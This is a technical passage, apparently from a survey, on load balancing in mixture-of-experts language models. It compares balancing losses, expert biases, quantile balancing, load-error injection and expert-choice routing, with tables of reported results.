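| 43 and 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.862 |
| 43 and 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 128, with buffer | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.779 |

Balancing over larger groups of sequences improved every score in the table. Most of the benefit came before the group reached 128 sequences. In the smallest model, increasing the group from two sequences to eight helped more than increasing the experts per token from four to six, which takes 50% more expert computation.

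Balancing over a larger group of tokens could help because the group contains more varied text or because it gives a less noisy estimate of the load. To separate these explanations, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of tokens from the global batch, equal in number to a microbatch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch (8.038) and well below the microbatch result (8.167). The variety of the text therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

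A smaller α could not make up for balancing within microbatches either. Reducing α from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered the microbatch model's perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, about a tenth of the gain from global balancing, and reducing it further to 0.001 raised perplexity to 8.159.

The number of sequences used for balancing matters most early in training. In another set of 100,000-step runs, perplexity was 7.383 when the model balanced over two sequences throughout and 7.199 when it balanced over 512. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, so the first tenth of training accounted for almost half of the loss in quality. Switching from 512 to two after 50,000 steps gave 7.373, so the model lost nearly all the benefit of the first half.

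Global balancing slows training because the load can be uneven within each microbatch. In the 43-billion-parameter model, a training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55, an increase of 5.8%. Communication accounted for only about one percentage point of that increase. Adding a microbatch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight reduced the time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

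DeepSeek-V3 similarly balances load at two scales. Its expert biases balance the load over the whole batch, and a sequence-wise loss prevents extreme imbalance within any one sequence. Earlier DeepSeek models also had losses for the load on each device and for the communication between devices, according to Wang and Kantarcioglu. These follow the same pattern as the expert-level loss. A device-level loss leaves the router freer to choose among the experts on each device, since the hardware needs only the devices to be evenly loaded.

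Molodtsov and colleagues' Hi-MoE also treats the two levels separately. Each token uses a fixed number of experts from every device's group. One added loss spreads gate weights more evenly among the selected experts, and another encourages decisive scores across all the experts. A seven-billion-parameter version trained on 58 billion tokens had 5.6% lower perplexity than the open model OLMoE-7B, and its load was 40% more even.

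### The cost to specialisation

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that top-1 routing can divide a batch equally among experts even when they are strongly specialised. The proof shows only that such a division exists, and training may not reach it.

Qiu and colleagues found that microbatch balancing suppresses specialisation by subject. No expert received more than 15% of the selections they measured on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics, and three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts.

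*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the harm from a balancing loss could build up. The loss sends some tokens to experts that don't suit them, so different experts train on similar tokens and their outputs become more alike. The router then has less evidence for preferring one expert to another, and its scores become more uniform. Its choices of expert then become more random, which mixes the experts' training tokens further.

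In their fine-tuning experiments, models with no balancing loss did better than models with the ordinary balancing loss, although the load was far less even. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MaxVio settled at 6.14 without the loss and 2.48 with it. Shazeer and colleagues' model did much worse without balancing, but the two results are compatible because they trained from scratch, when neglected experts have learned nothing. Fine-tuning starts with experts that already work and lasts only a few hundred steps.

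### How balancing affects the router's geometry

The balancing gradient may also weaken the match between the router and its experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) starts from the fact that the gradient on an expert's row of the router matrix is a multiple of the token's vector x, and so is the gradient on each row of the expert's own first matrix. Over training, the router's row and the expert's rows therefore accumulate the same token vectors, with different weights.

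If the router and an expert share a training history, a token that gets a high router score for that expert should also produce a strong response inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues found this relationship in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a Qwen3 model, using the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. In OLMoE it was already present after 5,000 training steps. Lv and colleagues designed their coupling loss to enforce such a match, but ordinary training seems to produce some of it without that loss.

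In another test, Ahrac and colleagues checked whether the experts use the direction of the router's row. They removed that direction from the selected experts' inputs in one OLMoE layer at a time, while keeping the choice of experts and the gate weights fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, the loss rose 1.6 to 54 times as much as it typically did when they removed other directions taken from the same experts' weights.

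The language-modelling loss updates only the selected experts' rows, provided the gate weights don't depend on the other logits, but the balancing loss updates every row on every token because Pᵢ comes from a softmax over all the experts. Token vectors usually have a nonzero average, so Ahrac and colleagues expected these updates to add a common component to the rows and make them more alike.

They trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights. Each model had 64 routed experts per layer and sent each token to six of them. One used the Switch balancing loss, and the other balanced the load with expert biases. The table gives the average cosine similarity between different rows of the router matrix after 50 billion tokens.

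| Expert layer | With the balancing loss | With biases only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The difference is large, but the balancing loss may not be its only cause, because the first model also had a router z-loss and the second did not. The balancing loss's gradients with respect to a token's N logits sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent it cannot shift all the rows in a common direction, although it can make them more alike by shrinking their differences. The z-loss pushes all of a token's logits the same way, so it can add the common component that Ahrac and colleagues describe. AdamW complicates this argument because it rescales each entry separately. A run with the balancing loss but no z-loss would show how much each one contributes.

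### A router made of averages

If a router's rows mostly summarise the tokens each expert has received, a plain average of those tokens should work nearly as well as a trained matrix. Ahrac and colleagues tested this with a router based on K-means, a clustering method that represents each group by the average of its members. Each expert has a centroid cᵢ, and its score for a token is

sᵢ = cosine similarity of cᵢ and x + bᵢ

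The token goes to the six experts with the highest scores. After each step, each expert's centroid moves 1% of the way towards the average vector of the tokens the expert has just received. Its bias bᵢ rises if the expert has too few tokens and falls if the expert has too many. No part of this router learns by gradient descent.

The table compares it with trained routers in the same one-billion-parameter design. C4 and the Pile are collections of text that the models did not train on.

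| Router | Training perplexity | C4 perplexity | Pile perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, balancing loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 11.82 | 0.526 |
| Trained, biases and sequence-wise loss | 15.03 | 20.44 | 11.77 | 0.102 |
| Trained, biases only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 11.76 | 0.084 |
| K-means with biases | 15.40 | 21.01 | 12.09 | 0.037 |

The K-means router had the most even load, and its perplexity was only about 3% higher than the best trained router's. Averaging therefore seems to account for much of what a router learns. But the biases must account for some of the even load, since they also reduced a trained router's load imbalance to 0.084.

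The remaining gap came mostly from unusual tokens. The K-means model's loss was 0.061 higher than the bias-only model's on the rarest 10% of tokens, but no different on the most frequent ones. The gap was also 2.7 times as large for tokens near the boundary between selected and unselected experts as for those furthest from it. Both results make sense because an average represents typical tokens well.

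The router rows in the model with the balancing loss were about three times as similar, on average, as those in the bias-only model, but its training perplexity was only 0.5% higher. In a model of this size, the greater similarity did little measurable harm to language modelling. Ahrac and colleagues tested only this design, and a larger model might be more sensitive.

### Adding losses for orthogonality and variance

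Guo and colleagues keep the balancing loss and add two others to counteract its side effects. Write uⱼ for the output of expert j on a token. The orthogonality loss is

Σ over tokens Σⱼ≠ₖ ‖ (uⱼ · uₖ) / (uₖ · uₖ + ε) · uₖ ‖²

where j and k are experts that both processed the token, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each term is the squared length of the part of one output that points along another. The loss is zero when all the outputs are at right angles, so that no expert repeats another's contribution. It needs at least two experts per token and would do nothing with top-1 routing.

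The variance loss acts on the router:

−(1/N) Σ over tokens Σⱼ (sⱼ − s̄ⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is expert j's gate weight for a token and s̄ⱼ is its average over the batch. Because of the minus sign, training increases the variance, so each expert gets high weights on some tokens and low weights on others. The experts' averages can still be equal. If half the tokens have weights (1, 0) and half (0, 1), both experts average 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum.

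Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 16 billion parameters separately for each of 11 benchmarks, using 6,000 examples each time. The results below are averages of the scores they reported.

| Model | Ordinary balancing loss | With both added losses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 24.8 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 44.3 | 48.7 |

The additions reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45% and left the load about as even as before. The load was still uneven in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had a MaxVio of 2.48, meaning that the busiest expert received almost three and a half times the mean load.

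The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues also tested two other versions of the balancing loss, named after GShard and ST-MoE. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B these averaged 28.1 and 28.6, compared with 24.8 for the ordinary version, although all three use much the same formula. Differences in settings can evidently change the average by nearly four points, about half the reported gain for that model. The experiments also cover only short fine-tuning runs, so they don't show whether the extra losses help when a model trains from scratch.

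### φ-balancing

*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the balancing loss to even out the average router scores over all the training data rather than within each batch. It measures imbalance with a strictly convex function φ that treats all experts alike, so φ is lowest when the average scores are equal.

Computing φ on each batch would give the wrong target. In the example with code and poetry, each microbatch is completely one-sided, so φ is high in both, although it would be at its minimum for the two together. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a running average m of the batch averages P, and use it to set a price for each expert:

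m ← (1 − η) m + η P

loss = α N Σ qᵢ Pᵢ, with q = ∇φ(m)

Within a step, the derivatives ∂φ/∂mᵢ act as fixed weights, like f in the ordinary loss, and only P carries a gradient. If φ is half the sum of squares, the derivative is mᵢ, which gives nearly the ordinary loss, except that it also depends on earlier batches. Chen and colleagues recommend negative entropy, φ(m) = Σ mᵢ ln mᵢ, whose derivative is ln mᵢ + 1.

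Because of its logarithm, negative entropy pushes tokens towards a nearly unused expert much more strongly than the sum of squares does. With eight experts, an average one has m = 0.125. If another has m = 0.001, the penalty for routing tokens to it is lower by 0.124 with the sum of squares and by 4.8 with negative entropy.

Chen and colleagues compared choices of φ in small language models with 16 experts per layer, two of them active per token.

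| Choice of φ | Validation loss | MaxVio of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | 3.084 | 0.104 |
| Sum of squares | 3.098 | 0.610 |
| Softplus | 3.125 | 0.810 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.142 | 0.770 |

With the sum of absolute values, the balancing loss penalizes every expert equally, so by the formula it has no effect on the router. That run is therefore effectively a test without balancing, and it had the highest validation loss. The MaxVio column can be misleading because Chen and colleagues computed it from average router scores, not token counts. If every token had scores of 0.51 and 0.49 for two experts, MaxVio would be 0.02, even though one expert received every token.

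In a larger model with 986 million active parameters, MMLU scores depended less on batch size with φ-balancing than with the ordinary loss. With batches of 32 sequences, φ-balancing scored 42.9 and the ordinary loss 42.0. With batches of 512, the scores were 43.2 and 42.7. The smaller gap at 512 agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that ordinary balancing improves when it covers more varied text. When used to fine-tune the three models that Guo and colleagues had used, φ-balancing raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 2.0 to 2.7 points over the ordinary loss.

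The running average may not be the main reason for these gains. The best values of η were 0.6 to 0.7, so the latest batch makes up about two thirds of m and batches more than two steps old contribute little, even though the method is meant to balance over the whole dataset. Tracking token counts instead of router scores made no consistent difference. Changing φ from the sum of squares to negative entropy lowered the validation loss with the averaging unchanged, so the steep penalty for neglected experts probably matters more.

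## Balancing by adjusting each expert's bias

To avoid the conflict between a balancing loss and the language-modelling loss, Wang and colleagues give each expert a bias that gradient descent does not update. The layer adds this bias to the expert's score when it selects experts. A simple rule raises the bias if the expert is underloaded and lowers it if the expert is overloaded. DeepSeek-V3 used this method. Kimi K3 also has expert biases but computes them differently.

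### A bias that affects selection only

For a token with scores sᵢ, the layer selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is the bias of expert i. The gate weights still come from sᵢ alone.

In the earlier example with eight experts, the sigmoid scores were 0.88 for expert 1, 0.82 for expert 4 and 0.62 for expert 2. Suppose expert 4 has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.15, expert 2 has been underused and has a bias of +0.10, and the other biases are zero. Expert 2 then has an adjusted score of 0.72 and expert 4 has 0.67, so the token goes to experts 1 and 2. Their rescaled gate weights are 0.59 and 0.41, computed from the original scores of 0.88 and 0.62 without the biases.

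The bias adds no gradient of its own because it never multiplies an expert's output. It still affects learning indirectly by changing which experts process a token, and therefore what those experts and the router learn from that token.

After each batch, training counts the tokens that each expert received and updates the biases:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(mean load − loadᵢ)

The step size u is usually 0.001. An expert's bias falls by u if its load is above the mean and rises by u if its load is below the mean, however large the difference.

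The new biases apply only from the next batch. If the current batch set its own biases, later tokens in a text could affect which experts process earlier ones. During training, the model could then use information about the tokens it has to predict, and that information would not be available when it generates new text.

### Results against a balancing loss

Wang and colleagues trained models of two sizes, the smaller on 100 billion tokens and the larger on 200 billion. Each layer had 64 routed experts, six of them active per token. The table gives results on about 70 million tokens of held-out text, with MaxVio averaged over the layers.

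| Parameters | Balancing method | Perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion | Loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 0.04 |

The biases made the load far more even, while perplexity fell by only about 0.6%. A stronger loss would have evened out the load further, but Wang and colleagues found that it noticeably raised perplexity. With softmax scores instead of sigmoids, the biases again balanced the load much better (a MaxVio of 0.03 instead of 0.94), but perplexity was almost the same (9.599 instead of 9.604).

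Some of the small gain in perplexity may come from balancing over more tokens rather than from using biases. Wang and colleagues define the balancing loss over a single sequence, whereas the biases respond to the load over a whole batch. In Qiu and colleagues' smallest model, extending the loss to the global batch lowered perplexity by 1.6%, more than the biases lowered it here.

### The size of the step

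Wang and colleagues chose a step of 0.001. With a step of 0.0001, the biases took too long to even out the load early in training, and with 0.01 they kept overshooting later on, which made the load uneven again.

They also tried making each step proportional to the load error. This lowered MaxVio slightly, from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040, but did not improve perplexity, which was between 9.51 and 9.53, compared with 9.50. Multiplying the scores by a bias instead of adding one gave perplexities between 9.52 and 9.54.

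A good step size depends on the range of the scores. Su Jianlin points out in *MoE World Tour* that 0.001 suits sigmoid scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and that a different scoring function needs a new value. Even with sigmoid scores, one step size may not suit every layer. The first few layers are often hard to balance, so some designers give them ordinary feed-forward networks instead of experts.

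### DeepSeek-V3's combination

DeepSeek-V3 balanced its experts mainly by adjusting their biases in steps of 0.001. It also used a sequence-wise loss with the same f·P form as the Switch loss. Keeping the weight of this loss small limits its interference with language modelling.

Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* that the two methods are not fully compatible. The load f depends on the biases, but the average score P usually does not. An expert with a large positive bias can therefore receive many tokens even though its scores are low. The loss then lowers those scores to reduce the load, even though they did little to cause it.

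DeepSeek's developers froze the biases during continued pretraining, a later stage in which a model often trains on a different mix of text. In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team tested the effect of freezing on their own models. In a model that used 10 of 768 experts per token, MaxVio stayed between 6 and 7 with frozen biases. With very small bias updates instead, it fell to 1.4, and the language-modelling loss stayed within 0.001 of the frozen model's. Full-sized updates gave the highest loss, so some caution seems justified at this stage, but freezing the biases completely was unnecessary.

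### Biases as prices

A fixed step takes many batches to correct a large imbalance. Quantile balancing, which Su introduced in February 2026, instead computes how large each bias has to be.

Suppose a batch has T tokens and a layer has N experts, and let sₜᵢ be the score of expert i for token t. Let dₜᵢ be 1 if the token uses the expert and 0 if it does not. The best balanced assignment is the solution to this problem:

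maximise Σ dₜᵢ sₜᵢ over all tokens and experts

subject to Σᵢ dₜᵢ = k for every token, and Σₜ dₜᵢ = Tk/N for every expert

The first condition gives each token k experts, and the second gives each expert an equal load. Checking every possible assignment would take far too long, but prices offer a way around this. Give every expert a price βᵢ, which a token has to pay to use it, and give every token a cutoff cₜ, the least that an expert must be worth to it after paying. The total then becomes

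Σ dₜᵢ (sₜᵢ − βᵢ − cₜ) + k Σ cₜ + (Tk/N) Σ βᵢ

If the two conditions hold, the prices and cutoffs cancel out and this equals the original total score. For given prices and cutoffs, it is largest when dₜᵢ is 1 wherever sₜᵢ − βᵢ exceeds cₜ, and 0 elsewhere. That leaves a function of the prices and cutoffs alone:

D = Σ max(0, sₜᵢ − βᵢ − cₜ) + k Σ cₜ + (Tk/N) Σ βᵢ

By a standard result of linear programming, called duality, the minimum of D equals the highest total score that any balanced assignment can reach. Its slopes show where the minimum lies:

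∂D/∂cₜ = k − (number of experts that exceed token t's cutoff)

∂D/∂βᵢ = Tk/N − (number of tokens whose cutoff expert i exceeds)

The first slope is zero when exactly k experts exceed the cutoff, so cₜ can be the (k+1)th-highest value of sₜᵢ − βᵢ. The second slope is zero when exactly Tk/N tokens select expert i. If more tokens select it, the slope is negative, so raising βᵢ lowers D.

Each expert's bias bᵢ equals −βᵢ, so selecting the k experts with the highest sₜᵢ + bᵢ for each token is the same as selecting those with the highest sₜᵢ − βᵢ. Wang and colleagues' rule therefore moves each βᵢ in the direction that reduces D, but always by the same small amount.

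Quantile balancing directly computes the best bias for each expert while holding the cutoffs fixed. Expert i reaches the cutoff of token t when its bias is at least cₜ − sₜᵢ, the required bias. Each expert should receive Tk/N tokens, so its new bias is the (Tk/N)th-smallest of its required biases in the batch, which is their k/N quantile. The method then subtracts the average bias from every expert's bias, which doesn't affect the routing.

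### Four tokens and two experts

In an example with four tokens, two experts and k = 1, each expert should receive two tokens. Both biases start at zero. Expert 1 has the higher score for every token, so all four go to it. Each token's cutoff is its second-highest score, which here is its score for expert 2.

| Token | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Required bias, expert 1 | Required bias, expert 2 | Adjusted scores after the update |
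|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.25 and 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 and 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.35 and 0.75 |

The second-smallest required bias is −1.5 for expert 1 and 0 for expert 2. Their average is −0.75, and subtracting it from each gives biases of −0.75 and +0.75. With these biases, token 1 still goes to expert 1, while tokens 3 and 4 move to expert 2. Token 2 has equal adjusted scores for the two experts, and if it stays with expert 1, each expert has two tokens.

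The total score falls from 4.9 to 4.0, the highest possible with an even split. Tokens 3 and 4 are the right ones to move because switching lowers their scores by only 0.5 and 0.4, compared with 1.5 for token 2 and 2 for token 1.

The assignment is the same whenever the two biases differ by between 0.5 and 1.5. The version above gives the upper end. Su's original version uses the next required bias in the list, which gives the lower end, with biases of −0.25 and +0.25 and token 3 on the boundary. With millions of tokens, neighbouring values are so close that the choice hardly matters.

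If every batch had these scores, the fixed-step rule would need about 250 batches to reach the same result, since a step of 0.001 for each expert changes the difference by 0.002 per batch.

### From the formula to training

One update does not generally solve the whole problem, because new biases change the cutoffs that the calculation held fixed. Su's method could repeat the two calculations until the results stop changing, but in training it makes one pass per step, starting from the previous step's biases. This takes less computation and avoids fitting the biases too closely to one batch.

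As with the fixed-step rule, the router must use the old biases for the current batch and update them afterward. The earlier *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing* (Sun, 2025) derived nearly the same calculation but updated the biases before routing the same batch. This kept the load fairly even from the first step. In a model with 64 experts, MaxVio peaked between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on how many passes the method made per batch, compared with 2.4 for a balancing loss and 2.7 for fixed-step biases. Training took about 14% less time than with the balancing loss.

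The effect on perplexity was less consistent. Sun's method gave values from 9.91 to 10.69 across the same settings, while the balancing loss gave 10.00. Using the current batch could also have leaked information about later tokens, although Su expects any leak to be small.

Sun also set only an upper limit on each expert's load, so the bias can lower an overloaded expert's routing scores but cannot raise an underused expert's scores above their original values. In Su's tests, this restriction slowed balancing considerably and often left neglected experts without tokens. Quantile balancing requires exactly equal loads, so its biases can also raise scores.

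Su reports that the method quickly balances the load even in the first expert layer, but usually has no significant advantage over fixed steps in layers they can already balance.

### Kimi K3 and quantiles across many devices

Kimi K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts per token, so each expert should receive one token in 56. According to Kimi's July 2026 announcement, quantile balancing replaced heuristic updates and removed a sensitive setting. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the model is in use, the router computes a sigmoid score for every expert, adds the biases to pick the top 16, and rescales the original scores of those 16 to get the gate weights. The router uses the token's full vector of 7,168 numbers, while the routed experts use a shorter version with 3,584.

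Finding a quantile is harder when the batch is spread over many devices, since no device has all the required biases. Su suggested computing a quantile for each part of the batch and averaging them, but the average can be far off. Suppose an expert should receive a quarter of eight tokens. On one device its required biases are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and on another they are 10, 11, 12 and 13. The quantiles on the two devices are their smallest values, 0 and 10, which average 5. The correct bias is 1, and a bias of 5 would give the expert four tokens instead of two.

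K3's training used histograms instead, according to Neitemeier and colleagues. Each device counts how many required biases fall into each of a set of ranges, and the devices add up their counts to find which range contains the quantile. The amount of data they exchange doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but they can locate the quantile only to within the width of one range.

Neitemeier and colleagues remove this remaining error with exact quantile balancing. Their required biases are 16-bit numbers, which have 65,536 possible values. They first count how many biases fall in each of 256 ranges to find the range that contains the quantile, then count how many take each of the 256 values in that range to find the quantile itself. For 256 experts, this takes half a megabyte of communication per layer, 128 times less than counting all 65,536 values at once.

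Other recent models also use biases. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model with quantile-balanced routing. The 400-billion-parameter model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) instead uses soft-clamped updates with momentum, which smoothly limit the size of each change and carry over part of earlier changes.

### Comparing the update rules

Jin and colleagues compared the methods in models that are even sparser than K3. They also proposed their own rule, ID balancing, which starts from each expert's relative error:

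eᵢ = (mean load − loadᵢ) / mean load

The bias changes by 0.006 · eᵢ after each batch. An expert with no tokens gains 0.006, while one with ten times the mean load loses 0.054. If an expert's imbalance has grown since the last batch, the rule also adds 0.006 times the change in eᵢ to its bias.

The models in the table have 18.9 billion parameters, use 3 of 768 experts per token, and were trained on 120 billion tokens. The first two MaxVio columns are averages over 20 layers, and the last is the highest value in any layer at any step.

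| Method | Language-modelling loss | MaxVio, whole run | MaxVio, last 1,000 steps | Highest MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 1.7527 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 70.8 |
| Fixed-step bias | 1.7426 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 211.2 |
| Quantile balancing | 1.7432 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 31.1 |
| ID balancing | 1.7426 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 15.3 |

The fixed-step rule reacted too slowly to a severe early overload. At the peak of the overload, one expert received 212 times the mean load, which at this sparsity means about 83% of tokens used it. By the end of training, the load was much more even, but some experts in several layers still received almost no tokens, a problem that MaxVio does not reveal.

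All three bias rules reached almost the same language-modelling loss, about 0.01 lower than with the balancing loss, or 1% in perplexity. A brief, extreme overload therefore had no visible effect on final quality in these runs, although on real hardware it would slow training and could exhaust a device's memory. The similar losses agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that proportional steps improve the balance but not the perplexity.

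Quantile balancing kept the load most even when Jin and colleagues held the learning rate at 2.3 times its usual peak, in a model that used 10 of 768 experts. Over the last 1,000 steps, MaxVio averaged 0.50 with quantile balancing, 0.64 with ID balancing, 1.38 with fixed steps and 3.14 with the balancing loss. Strengthening the balancing loss made the load less even. But quantile balancing recomputes the biases from each new batch, so they keep changing late in training. Averaging them over several steps made them steadier but slowed the early corrections.

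### Why global balance is not enough

An expert's bias is the same for every microbatch in a training step, whatever text the microbatch contains. Different microbatches can therefore overload different experts even when the load is balanced over the global batch.

Neitemeier and colleagues measured load balance in a model with 7.5 billion parameters that used 6 of 256 experts per token. After training on 100 billion tokens with exact quantile balancing, MaxVio was 0.74 over the global batch but 5.38 within a microbatch. These figures are for the worst layer, so they are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' averages.

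Chance cannot explain such a large difference. Even a microbatch with a single sequence of 16,384 tokens would give each expert 384 tokens on average. If the router assigned tokens to experts independently and with equal probability, the busiest expert would receive only about 15% more than the mean. Most of the imbalance must come from the router's tendency to send tokens in the same text to the same experts.

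As Wang and colleagues processed more tokens together, the load became steadily more even with biases, but stopped improving with a balancing loss. Pooling microbatches from many devices should therefore help, provided that they contain different kinds of text. Besides relying on the router, Kimi K3's developers built a training system that keeps the work on each device equal.

### Load-error injection

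To even out the load within microbatches, Neitemeier and colleagues return to the router's gradient. Their load-error injection computes each expert's relative overload in a microbatch:

ρᵢ = loadᵢ / mean load − 1

It then adds η ρᵢ to the gradient on expert i's score for every token in the microbatch, where η sets the strength. Gradient descent therefore lowers the scores of an expert with three times the mean load (ρ = 2) and raises those of an expert with no tokens (ρ = −1). This changes the router matrix rather than a bias, so the effect on a later token depends on that token's vector.

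Like load-error injection, the f·P loss acts through the gradient, but it scales each correction by the token's own scores and also factors in the other experts' loads. Load-error injection pushes an expert's score by the same amount for every token. Very large corrections made attention unstable with both methods, so Neitemeier and colleagues also tested versions that cap the size of the correction.

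The table shows the results after 100 billion tokens. Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts the text of six benchmarks, and lower is better.

| Method | Global MaxVio | Microbatch MaxVio | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles | 0.92 | 5.96 | 0.678 |
| Exact quantiles | 0.74 | 5.38 | 0.657 |
| Exact quantiles and f·P loss | 0.71 | 4.71 | 0.685 |
| Exact quantiles and load-error injection | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.676 |
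| Exact quantiles and bounded f·P loss | 0.74 | 4.30 | 0.676 |
| Exact quantiles and bounded load-error injection | 0.60 | 3.52 | 0.672 |

Load-error injection spread load more evenly across experts within microbatches than the f·P loss did, with similar or slightly better predictions. But exact quantiles alone gave the best predictions, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that balancing within microbatches makes predictions worse.

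Neitemeier and colleagues then trained for 500 billion tokens with the bounded version at several strengths. Accuracy is the average over four benchmarks.

| Strength η | Global MaxVio | Microbatch MaxVio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact quantiles only) | 0.44 | 5.14 | 48.25% |
| 0.000005 | 0.94 | 4.68 | 50.53% |
| 0.00002 | 0.63 | 4.15 | 48.56% |
| 0.00008 | 0.48 | 3.54 | 48.00% |

Neitemeier and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance. The fall in microbatch MaxVio is fairly convincing because it continues with every increase in the correction's strength. The accuracy figures are harder to trust, since the weakest correction gained 2.3 points and the next one up gained only 0.3. The advantage of exact over averaged quantiles is also uncertain because it came mostly from MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions),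 while two of the other benchmarks hardly changed.

They also did not measure training speed. At a microbatch MaxVio of 3.54, the busiest expert in the worst layer still received about four and a half times the mean load, but the resulting delay depends on which other experts share its device.

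## Routers that guarantee equal load

Balancing losses and expert biases even out the load over many training steps. Another approach builds equal load into the selection rule, so that no expert can be overloaded at any step. Most of these rules compare tokens with one another, which causes problems when a model generates text one token at a time.

### Expert choice

Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, reversed the usual selection. With token choice, each token picks its k highest-scoring experts. With expert choice, each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it, and every expert picks the same number:

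tokens per expert = n · c / N

Here n is the number of tokens in the batch, N is the number of experts, and c is the average number of experts per token. The router still computes softmax scores for each token, and the scores of the selected token-expert pairs become the gate weights. Every expert fills its capacity exactly, so training needs no balancing loss.

The table shows both rules for six tokens and three experts, with k = 1 and c = 1. Each expert therefore picks two tokens under expert choice.

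| Token | Score, expert 1 | Score, expert 2 | Score, expert 3 | Token choice | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1 | none |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |

Token choice takes the highest score in each row, which gives loads of 4, 1 and 1. Expert choice takes the two highest scores in each column, so every expert gets two tokens. But token 2 uses two experts, token 3 goes to the expert with its second-highest score, and token 4 gets no expert and continues along the residual path.

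Such differences are common in practice, according to *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023). In one of Zhou and colleagues' models, where tokens used two experts on average, 23% of tokens had three or four and about 3% had more than four. Mixture of depths uses the same kind of selection to decide which tokens enter a block.

### Training speed and accuracy

With c = 2, expert choice does as much expert computation as GShard's top-2 routing. Zhou and colleagues found that it reached the same perplexity in less than half as many steps. Each GShard step took 20% longer because of its uneven load, so expert choice needed less than 42% of GShard's training time to reach that perplexity. Zhou and colleagues also report that it trained more than twice as fast as Switch routing. Expert choice had lower perplexity than Switch even with c = 0.5, when it did half as much expert computation.

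After fine-tuning on 11 language-understanding tasks, the largest model averaged 92.6% with expert choice, 90.3% with GShard routing and 88.9% with Switch routing. In a smaller model, limiting each token to two experts while keeping the load equal lowered the expert-choice average from 84.0% to 83.2%, close to GShard's 83.0%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from giving some tokens more experts than others, and little from equal load.

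The perplexity results are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues followed the training set-up of GLaM, a Google model that predicts text from left to right. If their models also predicted text this way, expert choice could have given the models information about the tokens they were supposed to predict. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not suit text generation, because it selects tokens using both past and future ones.

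### How later tokens affect earlier ones

In the example, expert 1 takes token 2 with a score of 0.65. If token 6 were a different word with a score of 0.70 for expert 1, the expert would take token 6 instead, and token 2 would leave the layer with a different vector. During text generation, token 6 does not exist yet when the model processes token 2, so the layer cannot apply the rule it used in training.

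The same dependence leaks information about later tokens during training. The model uses token 2's vector to predict token 3, but that vector depends partly on the scores of later tokens, including token 3. This can lower the training loss without making the model better at writing new text. Setting expert biases from the current batch would also leak information.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much information the routing could carry. They counted the ways in which N experts can each pick their share of the tokens, took the logarithm, and divided by the number of tokens. If each token uses K experts on average, and R = K/N, one layer can carry more than

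K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token

With 16 experts and an average of two per token, the routing pattern in one layer can carry 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per token. Nine such layers can carry about 50 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15. The actual leak must be smaller than this capacity, because a token's experts depend largely on its own vector.

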